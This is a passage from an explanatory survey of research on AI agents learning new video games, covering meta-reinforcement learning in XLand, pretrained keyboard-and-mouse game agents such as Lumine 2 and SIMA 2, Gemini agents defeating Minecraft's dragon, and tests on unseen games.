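Lake and colleagues argue that learning as fast as people do requires causal models, which represent what makes things happen in a game. They think such models should build on abilities that appear early in childhood, including a basic grasp of how objects behave and of other agents' goals. Their best argument is that people can switch goals without more practice. Someone who has learned Frostbite can try to lose as quickly as possible, collect the most fish, or beat a friend by only a few points. DQN learns action values for only one goal, a high score, so it would have to retrain for each of these. An agent with a causal model could use it to plan for the new goal instead.

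Others argue that a general network could acquire the same knowledge from broad enough training. They object that comparing practice times is unfair, because a person comes to Frostbite after years of seeing, moving and playing other games, while DQN starts with no experience. A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 hours of experience, compared with about 45,000 hours of play for all 49 of DeepMind's DQN agents combined.

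Lake and colleagues accept the objection and say it supports their case, because people's advantage is that they never start from scratch. They argue that a fast learner needs prior knowledge, whether or not it is inborn. But the objection means that the 500-fold figure compares the extra practice a person needs for one more game with all the training a network needs for its first. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for this difference in prior knowledge.

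Childhood experience doesn't explain everything either. A two-month-old has been alive for about 1,500 hours, many of them asleep, yet already expects objects to hold together as they move. Either evolution supplied much of this expectation or infants can learn it from very little experience. Supporters of broad training can reply that evolution was an immense amount of training. Lake and colleagues answer that evolution could change the brain's structure, whereas ordinary training only adjusts the weights of a network people designed, and adjusting weights may not be enough however much data there is.

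Early evidence that training on many games helps an agent learn new ones was modest. Lake and colleagues cite Actor-Mimic, which learned 13 Atari games by imitating specialist agents. It then took 1 or 2 million frames to reach scores in new games that might otherwise have taken 4 or 5 million. That is still about 5 to 9 hours of play, whereas Lake and colleagues informally estimate that people need a few minutes. But 13 games provide far less experience than a person gains in childhood.

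Vision-language models are a better test of the idea, because they train on huge collections of text and images. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of these models with 106 people on 100 games adapted from popular apps, with a limit of two minutes of game time per game. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. The models did worst in games that required memory, planning or learning how the game works, and Lake and colleagues would predict the last of these weaknesses. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the result shows only that the broad training of that time was not enough to match human scores.

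Games may also favour people because of how they are designed, regardless of how people learn. Togelius and colleagues, quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, argue that well-designed games are "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". For example, a designer draws a key because players know what keys do. An agent with different but equally rich knowledge would do worse in such games, much as people did when Dubey and colleagues replaced the enemy with coins.

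The experiments with people and EMPA strongly suggest that suitable knowledge speeds up learning, but they don't establish how a machine should get that knowledge. EMPA shows that the knowledge can be built in for simple games whose rules can be expressed in a known language. Tsividis and colleagues expect that other researchers may reach the same speed with less built-in structure by training agents on many tasks so that they learn how to learn.

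## Training agents to learn new games quickly

Tsividis and colleagues were describing meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to improve quickly at games it hasn't played before. According to *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023), the usual goal is a policy that can adapt to any new task from a given distribution with as little data as possible. The distribution is the range of games that training draws from and how often each one comes up.

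The agent learns at two speeds. Within a session, it plays one game several times with its weights fixed, and it remembers what it saw, what it did and what rewards it received in earlier attempts. Between sessions, ordinary reinforcement learning changes the weights so that the agent makes better use of its memory. When the trained agent meets a new game, it improves by using its memory alone, which is called in-context learning.

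### Why early exploration pays

Training maximises the total over a whole session, averaged over the games in the distribution:

objective = average over games of (return on attempt 1 + return on attempt 2 + … + return on attempt k)

Suppose every game has two doors, and the agent may open one on each attempt. The left door always gives 6 points. The right door gives 10 points in half the games and nothing in the other half, and this doesn't change during a session. The agent must open the right door to find out which kind of game it is in.

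With one attempt, the left door is better, because it pays 6 and the right door pays 5 on average. With more attempts, opening the right door first earns 1 point less on average on that attempt, but the agent learns which door to open afterward. In half the games, it stays with the right door and earns 10 on every later attempt. In the others, it switches to the left door and earns 6, so its later attempts pay 8 on average.

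| Attempts in the session | Always open the left door | Try the right door first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 |
| 5 | 30 | 37 |

Agent57 needed a novelty bonus to make it explore, but here exploring raises the agent's total score across attempts. This works only if the agent's memory lasts from one attempt to the next. Otherwise, the agent would know no more on the second attempt than on the first, and training would teach it to open the left door every time.

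Researchers can also give later attempts less weight. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) normally uses three attempts and a discount of 0.6 per attempt. With these settings, trying the right door first changes the expected total by −1 + 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.36 = 0.92, so it is still worthwhile. With a discount of 0.3, the change would be −0.22, and the agent should take the 6 points.

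### XLand

An agent trained on a distribution of two-door games would learn only about doors. To provide more variety, DeepMind built XLand, a 3D simulation that generates tasks by combining a game, a world and other players. The agent sees the world in first person and receives a written goal, such as standing near a purple cube or seeing an opponent without being seen.

DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes five generations of agents. Each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which included about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The software chose tasks that were neither too hard nor too easy for the current agent. The accompanying paper, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), reports that each generation learned from the previous generation's best agent.

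The final agents earned some reward in every generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for people. They could also play hand-designed games they had not trained on, such as hide and seek and capture the flag. However, an agent counted as taking part in a task if it earned reward on even a single step, and DeepMind scaled the scores against its own trained agents, not against people.

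These were tests of zero-shot play. The agents showed some trial and error, moving objects around until they reached a rewarding state and then stopping, though DeepMind notes that this often looked accidental. They could also learn a complex new task that agents starting from scratch could not learn at all, but this took 30 minutes of further training, which changed their weights.

### The Adaptive Agent

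*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent trained to learn within a session. The agent, called Adaptive Agent or AdA, played a version of XLand with added rules about objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might be replaced by a purple cube when they came close together. The game could hide all or part of a rule, so AdA had to experiment. In each training session, AdA made one to six attempts at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. It kept its memory between attempts and lost it when the task changed.

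Most randomly generated tasks would waste the agent's practice time, so the researchers used a curriculum, which selects tasks according to the agent's current ability. One version compared AdA with a policy that did nothing, and used the results to reject unsuitable tasks. A more effective version chose tasks with high regret, the gap between the reward the agent gets and the reward it could get. If AdA scores 5 points where 20 are possible, its regret is 15. Regret is zero for both mastered and impossible tasks, so choosing tasks with high regret avoids both.

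Nobody knows the best possible score for billions of tasks, so the software estimated regret from errors in the agent's predictions. It kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimates and replaced the lowest-ranked task whenever it found one with a higher estimate. Both versions worked much better than choosing tasks at random, and the tasks they chose became more complex as AdA improved.

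The single-player AdA had about 353 million weights and trained for 100 billion steps, or more than a century of play, using a pool of 25 billion possible tasks. It improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. In one human-designed task, it tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then carried it out more efficiently on later attempts. After eight attempts, it did almost as well as a copy that had trained further on the test tasks.

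The researchers also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed held-out tasks. AdA's median score rose with practice at least as steeply as theirs, especially over the first few attempts. This supports the claim that AdA adapted as quickly as people did, but not that it played better, because the human players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. AdA also had a century's worth of prior training in XLand, which the people lacked.

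AdA could not solve a few tasks, including one called Spacer Tool that people could solve. In Spacer Tool, the player must use one object to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand. Showing AdA a human demonstration helped in some tasks but did not enable it to solve ones like this.

### Why the range of tasks limits the agent

Like people and EMPA, an agent trained this way learns quickly because of what it already expects of a new game. In the two-door games, it expects the right-hand door to be worth testing. If that door had held the prize in every training game, the agent would have learned to go right without checking. If a new game hid the prize under a rug, the agent's training would not have taught it to look there.

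*From Memories to Maps* (2025) shows how useful such expectations can be. A meta-trained agent did much better than Q-learning agents given the same experience of a task, partly because it had learned to work out which action undoes another. Assuming that actions can be undone helps in a maze but would lead to mistakes in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push a box into a corner but can't pull it out.

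A network trained on too few tasks may memorise them. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) trained networks on simple prediction problems and consistently found that they shifted from memorising to generalising as the tasks became more varied. How widely the tasks are spread also matters. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied both the number of tasks and their spread, using 480 models. Some models trained on many tasks from a narrow range did well on new tasks within that range but badly on tasks outside it. Neither study used games, but agents trained on XLand's billions of tasks could have the same weakness if those tasks are all alike in some respect.

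Bauer and colleagues tested whether the number of training tasks matters by training agents on pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks. Agents of the same size scored higher on held-out tasks after training on the larger pool, and the larger agent gained more from it. Larger networks also generally did better, particularly when they had several attempts, but they gained less from their size when the training tasks were simpler. The experiments used one training run per setting. Every test took place in XLand, so the evidence that more tasks help is limited to that family of tasks.

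The length of training sessions also affected how long AdA kept improving. When it trained with at most six attempts per session, it stopped improving after about 13 attempts. Training with up to 24 attempts per session and a longer memory let it keep improving for more than half an hour.

### Learning within a session in 2025 and 2026

More recently, researchers have tried to build systems that cover tasks with less in common. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) trained one network with 928 million weights on recordings from 209 tasks in ten domains, including driving, controlling robot hands and heating buildings. The network receives a shuffled sample of experience from a task and learns to predict what a skilled agent would do next.

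Polubarov and colleagues tested the network on 46 unseen tasks from the same domains. In eight of the ten domains, it did about as well starting without any information about a task as it did when given expert demonstrations first. It did worse without them in the other two, and the researchers conclude that its ability to explore is still limited. The network also can't work in an entirely new domain, because each group of tasks with the same kinds of observation and action has its own input and output layers. A network trained to drive, for example, would have no input layer for an Atari screen.

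Language models avoid this problem when a game can be described in text. Jiang and colleagues gave a model with 4 billion weights three attempts at each puzzle. After a failed attempt, the model wrote down what went wrong and what to try next, and training rewarded notes that led to a better next attempt. The model's success rate was 11 percentage points higher in Sokoban and 14 points higher in Minesweeper than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

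Agents produced by ordinary training gained little from extra attempts. One solved 48.8% of Minesweeper boards on the first attempt and only 51.6% within three attempts. Such an agent has learned one good way to play and tends to repeat it, whereas meta-training kept the model's play more varied.

*MAGE* (2026) reports that similar training also helped language agents adapt to opponents they had not faced before. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) uses a harder test, changing the game itself. It trains a model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and tests it on others such as Mastermind, where the observations and good strategies are quite different.

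### Games written by language models

XLand took a specialist team to build, but language models can now write games much more cheaply. In *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a game in JavaScript from a short prompt. Agents can train on the game at more than a million decisions per second on one machine with graphics processors. The games include copies of Atari and Procgen games with altered rules or levels.

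A generated game may run without errors and still be broken, for instance by rewarding the wrong player. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having the language model write games inside three fixed templates, one for placing pieces on a grid, one for betting and one for negotiating. The model supplies the rules, but it can't change the code that awards the win. Another model then writes the same game independently, and the researchers reject the game if the two versions ever differ on the outcome.

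This produced 26 new games. A small language model learned from a larger model's play on these games and three existing ones, and its average score on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5 to 62.5. Training on only the three existing games raised the average to 60.6, so most of the gain did not require the new games. Further training through self-play raised it to 64.9. Li and colleagues also found that transfer grew with the number of game families.

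In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) generated 3,300 environments for a few cents each. A language model trained on three families of these environments also did better on eight unseen families and on outside tests such as travel planning. This suggests that generated tasks can teach something general about solving problems, but the study didn't measure how quickly a model learns a new video game.

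### Whether the games teach only their engine

The main objection to this approach is that generated games usually share one engine, the software that controls how things look and move. An agent may learn that engine's regularities instead of how to learn. In XLand, every world has the same kinds of object and the same controls, and all of AdA's tests took place there. Training on more tasks from the same generator would not necessarily have prepared it for a game outside XLand, such as Pong.

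Some skills carry over to other game engines. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 41 Roblox games and scripts that could play them. A network learned to imitate these scripts and similar ones in Minecraft, then played five games it had never seen, all built in Unreal Engine. It averaged 0.640 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.473 for the best general-purpose model tested and 0.361 for a network trained on 1,600 hours of human play.

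The transfer depended heavily on whether the training games required the same skill. The table shows scores in three of the Unreal games after training on different kinds of Roblox games.

| Training games | Shooting monsters | Obstacle course | Dodging to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 0.722 | 0.066 | 0.108 |
| Running and jumping | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.139 |
| Dodging | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.744 |
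| Running and jumping, dodging | 0.000 | 0.233 | 0.427 |
| All three | 0.969 | 0.288 | 0.428 |
| None (random play) | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.088 |

Agents that had never practised combat scored nothing at shooting monsters. Adding games about running and jumping made agents worse at dodging, because they kept moving forward and fell. A version trained only on Minecraft averaged 0.028 over the five Unreal games. The researchers chose their mix of training games partly by looking at what public tests require, so the high average doesn't show how the network would do in a game that needs an unexpected skill. The network plays zero-shot, receiving only the current frame and an instruction, so it can't learn from its mistakes during a session.

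In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning. They first trained a model on human play from many games, including Minecraft, and then let it practise in 16 games they had built on shared engines. Its success rate in Minecraft rose from 10.5% to 38.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from combat tasks, where success rose from 12.5% to 52.3%. In tasks such as collecting wood, it rose only from 6.6% to 10.4%. Five of the 16 practice games involved combat, and none involved anything like chopping down a tree. In 34 browser games, success rose from 13.1% to 15.9%.

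Ouyang and colleagues divided a fixed number of practice sessions among 2, 4, 8 or 16 games and found that training on more games led to better transfer to Minecraft. This is some of the most direct evidence for training on many games. However, the larger sets also contained more sword fighting and other close combat, so the improvement may have come from the games' relevance to Minecraft rather than their variety.

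Supporters of open-ended generation reply that the generator doesn't have to depend on one engine. A language model can write games with new rules and physics, and a video model can create worlds without a conventional engine. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a text description into a playable world that stays coherent for minutes, according to *From Masks to Worlds* (2025). *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that an agent trained on video games could also act in such worlds, and suggests that better worlds and better agents could improve each other.

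This answers the objection in principle, just as moving the coin in some CoinRun levels would remove that game's shortcut, but generated games still tend to share features. A language model has learned what games are like from games that people made, and the checks that make its games trustworthy also restrict them, as the three templates in *GameSmith* do. A world that stays coherent for only a few minutes is also poorly suited to learning over many attempts, because its rules may change before the agent can use what it has found out. Some shared features are harmless, or even useful. If the games an agent will meet also contain gravity and solid walls, it should learn to expect them.

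Another way to avoid depending on one engine is to learn the rule that updates a network's weights rather than learning a policy. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) trained such a rule only on toy problems and found that it also worked on Atari games, which look nothing like them. *GREMLIN* (2026) tries to remove human game design altogether by learning a rule from 16 environments made of randomly generated neural networks, though it is unclear whether longer training would make that rule competitive. However, this approach reuses only the learning algorithm and still needs a new network for each Atari game.

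## Agents pretrained on recorded play and on language

XLand and similar projects make new games for agents to practise in. Most current multi-game agents learn instead from what people have already produced, including text, images and recordings of play. The usual method has four parts:

1. Start with a pretrained vision-language model.
2. Train it to imitate people by predicting a player's next action from the screen.
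3. Let it play through a keyboard and mouse or a gamepad, as people do.
4. Improve it through practice, using reinforcement learning.

Researchers hope the pretrained model will supply the general knowledge people bring to a new game, so that designers don't have to write it in by hand, as EMPA's did. Gato had already combined games and text, but it mostly imitated specialist agents rather than people. Not every system uses all four parts. NitroGen, for example, leaves out language. Practicing other games through reinforcement learning improved Player-1's results in Minecraft.

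### Using the same controls in every game

A person can give any of StarCraft's millions of possible commands by dragging a box around units, pressing a key and clicking the target. An agent that controls a mouse and keyboard can do the same, so nobody has to design special outputs for StarCraft.

*Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent from the Chinese company ByteDance with three basic actions: moving the mouse by some distance, clicking one of its buttons, and pressing one or more keys. Google DeepMind's agent in *SIMA 2* uses 96 keys and a mouse. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a gamepad with 16 buttons and two joysticks. Because each agent's controls stay the same from game to game, researchers can pool recordings from any number of games and train one network on all of them. Researchers from the game company miHoYo, which makes Genshin Impact,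 and several university collaborators have released a family of such models called GameScaling, according to TechNode's *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games through keyboard and mouse* (2026).

Ordinary controls take more steps, though. To craft a tool, an agent might need one command in a special-purpose interface but have to learn a dozen mouse movements and clicks in the game's menus. With less than 10 billion tokens of training data (a token is a small unit of text, image or action), Game-TARS's basic controls did no better in Minecraft than higher-level commands for working with menus. After training on more than 500 billion tokens, Game-TARS succeeded in Minecraft about twice as often as the best earlier agent. This comparison can't separate the effect of the controls from the effect of so much data, but the shared format made it practical to collect the data.

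The same button can also do different things. A key that makes the character walk in one game may open a map in another, and some players in NitroGen's recordings had changed their button settings. Luo and colleagues conclude that broad pretraining widens the range of interfaces an agent can use but doesn't remove the structure specific to each game, so the agent still has to work out what the controls do.

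### Stating goals in words

Minecraft has no score, so DreamerV3 needed a hand-written list of milestones. An agent that understands language can instead receive its goal as an instruction. DeepMind's first SIMA agent could follow hundreds of short instructions, such as "Go to the campfire". SIMA 2, which builds on Google's Gemini model, can also turn a broader request into a plan and discuss it with the user.

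Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but an instruction doesn't provide a way to measure success. In SIMA 2's self-improvement procedure, one Gemini model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and another model scores the attempts. This let SIMA 2 learn new skills in environments outside its original training. But the training depends on accurate scoring. If the scoring model scores a pile of wood as a campfire, training will reward the agent for piling up wood.

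### Learning from recordings

Training an agent to imitate people requires a record of what they pressed as well as what they saw, but most gameplay videos show only the screen. Magne and colleagues collected 71,000 hours of videos in which players display a picture of their gamepad in a corner, with the pressed buttons highlighted. They trained a network to identify the inputs from this picture. In tests on recordings with known inputs, it identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. The researchers then covered the picture before training their agent, NitroGen, so that it could not learn to copy the inputs from the screen.

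A network trained on all these videos predicted "no action" too often, so the researchers kept only stretches in which the player was pressing something at least half the time. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. The number of games somewhat overstates the variety, because only 91 games have more than 100 hours each and 15 games make up over a third of the total. About 35% of the hours come from action role-playing games.

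ByteDance's researchers recorded people describing their thoughts aloud at least three times a minute as they played. From these recordings, Game-TARS learned to reason at important moments instead of before every action, which would be impractical for an agent that acts every 50 to 100 milliseconds. The researchers also had to correct small delays in the recordings. If the software logs a jump slightly late, it pairs the jump with an image in which the character is already in the air. An agent trained on such pairs learns to recognise actions that have already happened instead of learning to choose the next one.

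Repetition caused another problem. In more than 90% of steps, a player simply continues the previous action, such as holding down a key to walk forward. A network could therefore be right more than 90% of the time by repeating whatever it did last, without ever learning when to turn or jump. Game-TARS gives repeated actions less weight in training:

weight of a step = (1/2)^(k − 1)

Here k is the number of consecutive steps with the same action, up to and including this one. Suppose a player walks forward for ten steps and then jumps. With equal weights, the jump makes up one-eleventh of the total. With the new weights, the ten walking steps add up to almost 2 and the jump counts as 1, so the jump makes up about a third.

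### Results in games the agents had not trained on

Lumine, another agent from ByteDance, trained on recorded play from only one game (Tan, Li and colleagues, *Lumine*, 2025). The table compares how researchers tested Lumine and the three agents above.

| Agent | Recorded play in training | New games in the tests | Further training on the new game first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-TARS | More than 20,000 hours | 3D browser games, a test based on Doom, a 3D simulator | No |
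| SIMA 2 | Seven commercial games and three research environments | ASKA, Minecraft | No |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games | An action role-playing game and a roguelike (a game with randomly generated levels) | Yes |
| Lumine | Genshin Impact | Wuthering Waves, Honkai: Star Rail | No |

NitroGen's best-known result is a relative gain of up to 52% in task completion in unseen games. Magne and colleagues trained a network on all the games but one, then trained it further on recordings of the missing game. They compared it with an identical network that started from random weights and learned from the same recordings. If the network trained from scratch completed 25% of its tasks, a 52% gain would mean the pretrained network completed 38%. The 52% gain was the highest for any type of task, in a test with 30 hours of recordings. The average gain was 10% when the researchers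 varied the amount of data.

This is evidence of transfer, but not of learning an unseen game, because someone else had to play the new game first. NitroGen also completed tasks in ten games without extra training, but its training videos may have included parts of those games. It chooses its actions from a single image, so it has no memory of failed attempts. Giving it more images did not help. The researchers also paused each game while it computed its next moves.

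*Game-TARS* reports that its agent played unseen 3D browser games almost as well as people new to them. The agent also outperformed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet in first-person shooting tests. Newer models have long since overtaken those three, and none of the three had trained specifically for fast mouse control. The shooting results are therefore better evidence that training for mouse control works than that Game-TARS understands new games better than those models do.

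SIMA 2 came much closer to human performance than the first SIMA. DeepMind tested it in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. ASKA looks different from the training games and has its own rules, but DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that it involves many of the same skills, such as gathering materials, crafting, using menus and fighting. One of the training games, Valheim, is also a Viking survival game. Success in ASKA therefore shows that skills carry over to a new game of a familiar kind. The researchers also tried SIMA 2 in The Gunk, a story-driven game that is less like the others, but did not measure its success there.

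Lumine's results seem to be only limited evidence against the idea that an agent must train on many games, because Lumine started from a vision-language model and so its training was much broader than one game. After training in Genshin Impact, it completed that game's five-hour opening storyline about as efficiently as people do. Without further training, it then finished missions of up to 100 minutes in Wuthering Waves and the whole five-hour opening chapter of Honkai: Star Rail. Both games resemble Genshin Impact, since Wuthering Waves is another open-world action game in a similar style and Star Rail comes from the same makers. But Star Rail's battles are turn-based, so copying the way people fight in Genshin Impact would not have been enough to win them.

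### Lumine 2 and whole storylines

In early December 2026, a team led by Weihao Tan released the successor to Lumine, an agent whose development Tan also led. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes the new agent as the first to complete the main storylines of modern big-budget games. It trained on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games, sees only the screen, and acts only through a keyboard and mouse. It finished Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23. It also made hours of progress in more than 30 other games, as different as World of Warcraft, Diablo IV and Death Stranding 2.

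*Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Lumine 2 builds on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, and was trained on 256 graphics processors. It looks at the screen and issues an action five times a second. The finished agent and the game run together on a single consumer graphics card. Lumine 2 finished the game in 23.7 hours, slightly faster than the average player, who takes about 27.3 hours.

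This is a large advance on Lumine's five-hour storylines. Unlike DreamerV3, Lumine 2 plays all of these games with one set of weights. To finish Cyberpunk 2077, an agent has to drive, fight, sneak past guards, manage equipment and choose what to say, often in places where the recordings don't show exactly what to do.

Finishing a storyline is still easier than its length suggests. Cyberpunk 2077 displays the current objective and marks a route to it, so a player rarely has to plan hours ahead. A player who dies can also reload a recent save. Faisal points out that the published results include no success rates for individual games and no count of retries. Without these figures, a completed run shows that the agent can finish the game, but not how often it would or how many times it failed along the way. Kaneko (2026) reports in the Japanese games magazine AUTOMATON that performance also varies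 by game and that the agent can be rather clumsy.

Lumine 2 also completed the main story of Phantom Liberty, an expansion of Cyberpunk 2077 that was not in its training data. Zou describes only the expansion as unseen, which implies that the training data included the main game. The expansion has new missions and places, but its controls, menus and combat are largely those of the main game, so it is more like a set of new CoinRun levels than a new game.

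According to Faisal, 14 of the 35 games in the tests were entirely absent from training, including Honkai: Star Rail and the action game Phantom Blade Zero. These games are better tests of generality, but the reported result is "hours of meaningful progress", which is hard to compare with a completed story or a human score. An agent can make progress in a long game while missing much of what a person would notice. The training data contained 134 games, many of them big-budget action and role-playing games, so any new game in those genres is likely to closely resemble some of them.

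### Why memory is now the main limit

Zou reports that low-level control is no longer the main bottleneck for Lumine 2. The agent's recurring failures involve remembering what it has seen and learning from it during play. It has a detailed memory of the last 24 seconds, or 120 images at five a second, and a longer record covering several minutes. A run of 23.7 hours is about 3,600 times as long as the detailed memory, and even a ten-minute record would cover less than 1% of it.

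The weights don't change during play, so the agent loses anything outside these memories. Suppose a guard tells the player that a door needs a blue key, and the player finds the key an hour later. A person would probably go back to the door. An agent with ten minutes of memory would have no record of the door or the guard, unless the game displayed a reminder. It could also not notice that it had already tried the same approach several times.

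One remedy is to keep everything. *AgentOdyssey* (2026) tested this in generated text games, which need much less memory than video. An agent built on GPT-5 that kept its whole history did better than agents with other kinds of memory, but worse than people. It also needed more computation as play went on, because it reread its growing history before each action. If each step adds 500 tokens, the agent reads about 2.5 million tokens over 100 steps and about 250 million over 1,000 steps. Asking the agent to reflect on its play added more text at each step, and it ran out of room for its history before finishing.

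### Writing programs instead of pressing keys

A general-purpose model that plays by writing programs can avoid some of the memory problem and the need for fast control. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in October, describes four agents that played this way. All four used Gemini 4 Argon, the same model DeepMind's researchers use for software work. They had a single goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the nearest thing Minecraft has to an ending.

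The agents started with nothing in a randomly generated world and received no human help during the run. Each one repeatedly wrote a short JavaScript program, ran it, and read the text it returned. A program might make the agent walk to a place and mine all the iron nearby. Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots, turned the commands into actions. The agents also kept notes in a shared memory and used the game's chat to divide the work.

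The agents defeated the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 2,783 programs. To find the underground portal that leads to the dragon, one agent threw two Eyes of Ender, items that fly toward the portal, from different places. It recorded the direction of each flight and calculated where the two lines crossed. That point was 1.3 kilometres from the agents' village and only 43 metres from the portal room.

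The run was inefficient. The agents died 605 times, and 22% of their programs ended in an error. They opened the portal after about 13 hours and then spent nearly 14 more in the dragon's world. Ten crystals kept restoring the dragon's health, but no agent pointed this out until about 21 hours into the run. Guides to Minecraft commonly mention the crystals, so the delay is surprising for a model with good knowledge of the game. Faldor and colleagues mention that human players take a median of 45 hours to finish. The run took 27 hours, but the four agents played for about 109 hours in total.

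The model calls up to the win cost about $520 at introductory prices, or $1,040 at the standard price. The total was $810, or $1,620 at the standard price, including a fifth agent that only observed and another day of play after the win. The agents processed about 1.35 billion input tokens, but the system had already processed and stored 91% of them, which reduced the cost.

The conditions also made the task easier than it is for a person at a screen. Mineflayer gives the agents exact data on nearby blocks and creatures, including blocks hidden behind rock, and on the dragon's internal state. An added component plans routes around obstacles. The game ran on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. They also describe only one run, which isn't enough to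 show how reliably the agents would win.

Other projects had recently beaten the dragon with more help. In September 2026 a single agent built on Claude Opus 5 did it on Normal difficulty, using 37 ready-made Minecraft commands. Another system won in a fixed world that speedrunners use, with the game on Peaceful, its easiest setting. Faldor and colleagues gave their agents only the standard library for controlling Minecraft, its route planner and general instructions for working in any environment, with no route or ready-made commands. This greatly reduces the game-specific design that DreamerV3 needed in Minecraft, but it depends on a library that other people wrote, and most games have nothing similar.

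### Whether guides were in the training data

Researchers usually call a game unseen if their recordings of play don't include it, but the agent may still know about the game. It is built on a vision-language model that also learned from the web, where popular games have walkthroughs, reviews and forum discussions. Researchers can fairly easily remove a game from their own recordings, but they would have to train the model again to remove every mention of the game from its pretraining data.

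Cyberpunk 2077 has been on sale since 2020, so there is plenty of text about its missions and about its expansion. Zou's description of the expansion as never seen during training is best read as referring to recorded play. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge Gemini's existing knowledge, and they tested SIMA 2 in Minecraft partly to find out whether the agent could act on it. They chose ASKA because it was recent, released to the public only in June 2024, so guides to it are scarcer but may still exist. Faldor and colleagues state that their run does not test whether Gemini 4 Argon can play a game it has never seen.

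Pretraining on text probably helps more with planning, puzzles and crafting than with fast control. Reading that a boss is weak to fire tells a player which weapon to use, but not how to dodge its attacks. NitroGen has no language input, so it can't take a plan directly from a guide.

An agent that has learned from guides is arguably not cheating, since people read them too. That is reasonable if the aim is to build a useful player or a tester for game studios, but the guides matter if the aim is to measure how well an agent learns, because Chollet's definition of intelligence takes prior knowledge into account. Researchers could separate recall from learning by changing a familiar game's rules. If a version of Minecraft required copper where the normal game requires iron, an agent that mainly recalls guides would keep trying iron, while one that learns from its failures would soon switch.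 The number of failed attempts before an agent switched would show how heavily it relied on the guides.

### Whether the agents get better as they play

Most results for these agents measure how well they perform, not how much they improve. A network can play a new game skilfully from the first minute because the game resembles those it was trained on, yet be no better ten hours later. SIMA 2 does learn in new environments through its self-improvement procedure, but this involves further training with tasks and scores from other models. Lumine 2 can adapt within a session only through its memory, which Zou identifies as its main weakness.

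The Gemini agents did learn some things during play. Nineteen minutes into the run, one of them warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command and explained how to avoid it. A function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs by all four agents. After repeated deaths in the dragon's world, they wrote down rules for surviving there, such as never waiting on the platform where players arrive. When an agent's working context grew too long, the agent replaced it with a shorter version and relied on its notes for the rest.

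*AgentOdyssey* measures this kind of learning more directly, by quizzing the GPT-5 agent about the game's world every 100 steps, and reports evidence that the agent learned during play. A clearer test for the Minecraft agents, which spent 14 hours on the dragon, would be to start them in a second random world, once with their notes and once without. If they took two hours with the notes and about 14 without them, the difference would measure what they had learned.

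## Tests on games the agent has never seen

A famous game is a poor test of learning if the agent may have read a guide to it. Games that nobody has written about are a safer test. Researchers have run such tests since 2005, and the tests differ mainly in how much the agent is told about the game before it starts. An agent given the full rules can look for a good move immediately, while one given only a picture and some buttons must first find out what the buttons do.

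### When the agent gets the rules

In General Game Playing, a competition that researchers at Stanford University started in 2005, a program receives the complete rules of a game a few minutes before play begins. The rules are written in a logical language and specify the starting position, the legal moves, the effect of each move and the conditions for winning. The organisers scramble the names in the rules, so a program can't recognise chess from the word "bishop".

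The first winners, Cluneplayer and Fluxplayer, analysed the rules for features that might show who was ahead, such as the number of pieces. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012 with Monte Carlo tree search, which can manage without such features. It plays out many imaginary games from the current position and records the average result of each move. It starts the next imaginary game with the move that has the highest value of

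average result + c × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of imaginary games so far, n is the number that began with this move, and c sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves the program has tried less often, like the bonus in Agent57's bandit.

Choosing moves by simulating games suits unfamiliar games because a simulation requires only the legal moves and the final result. But the program never has to discover the rules, so a win is evidence of good planning rather than of learning.

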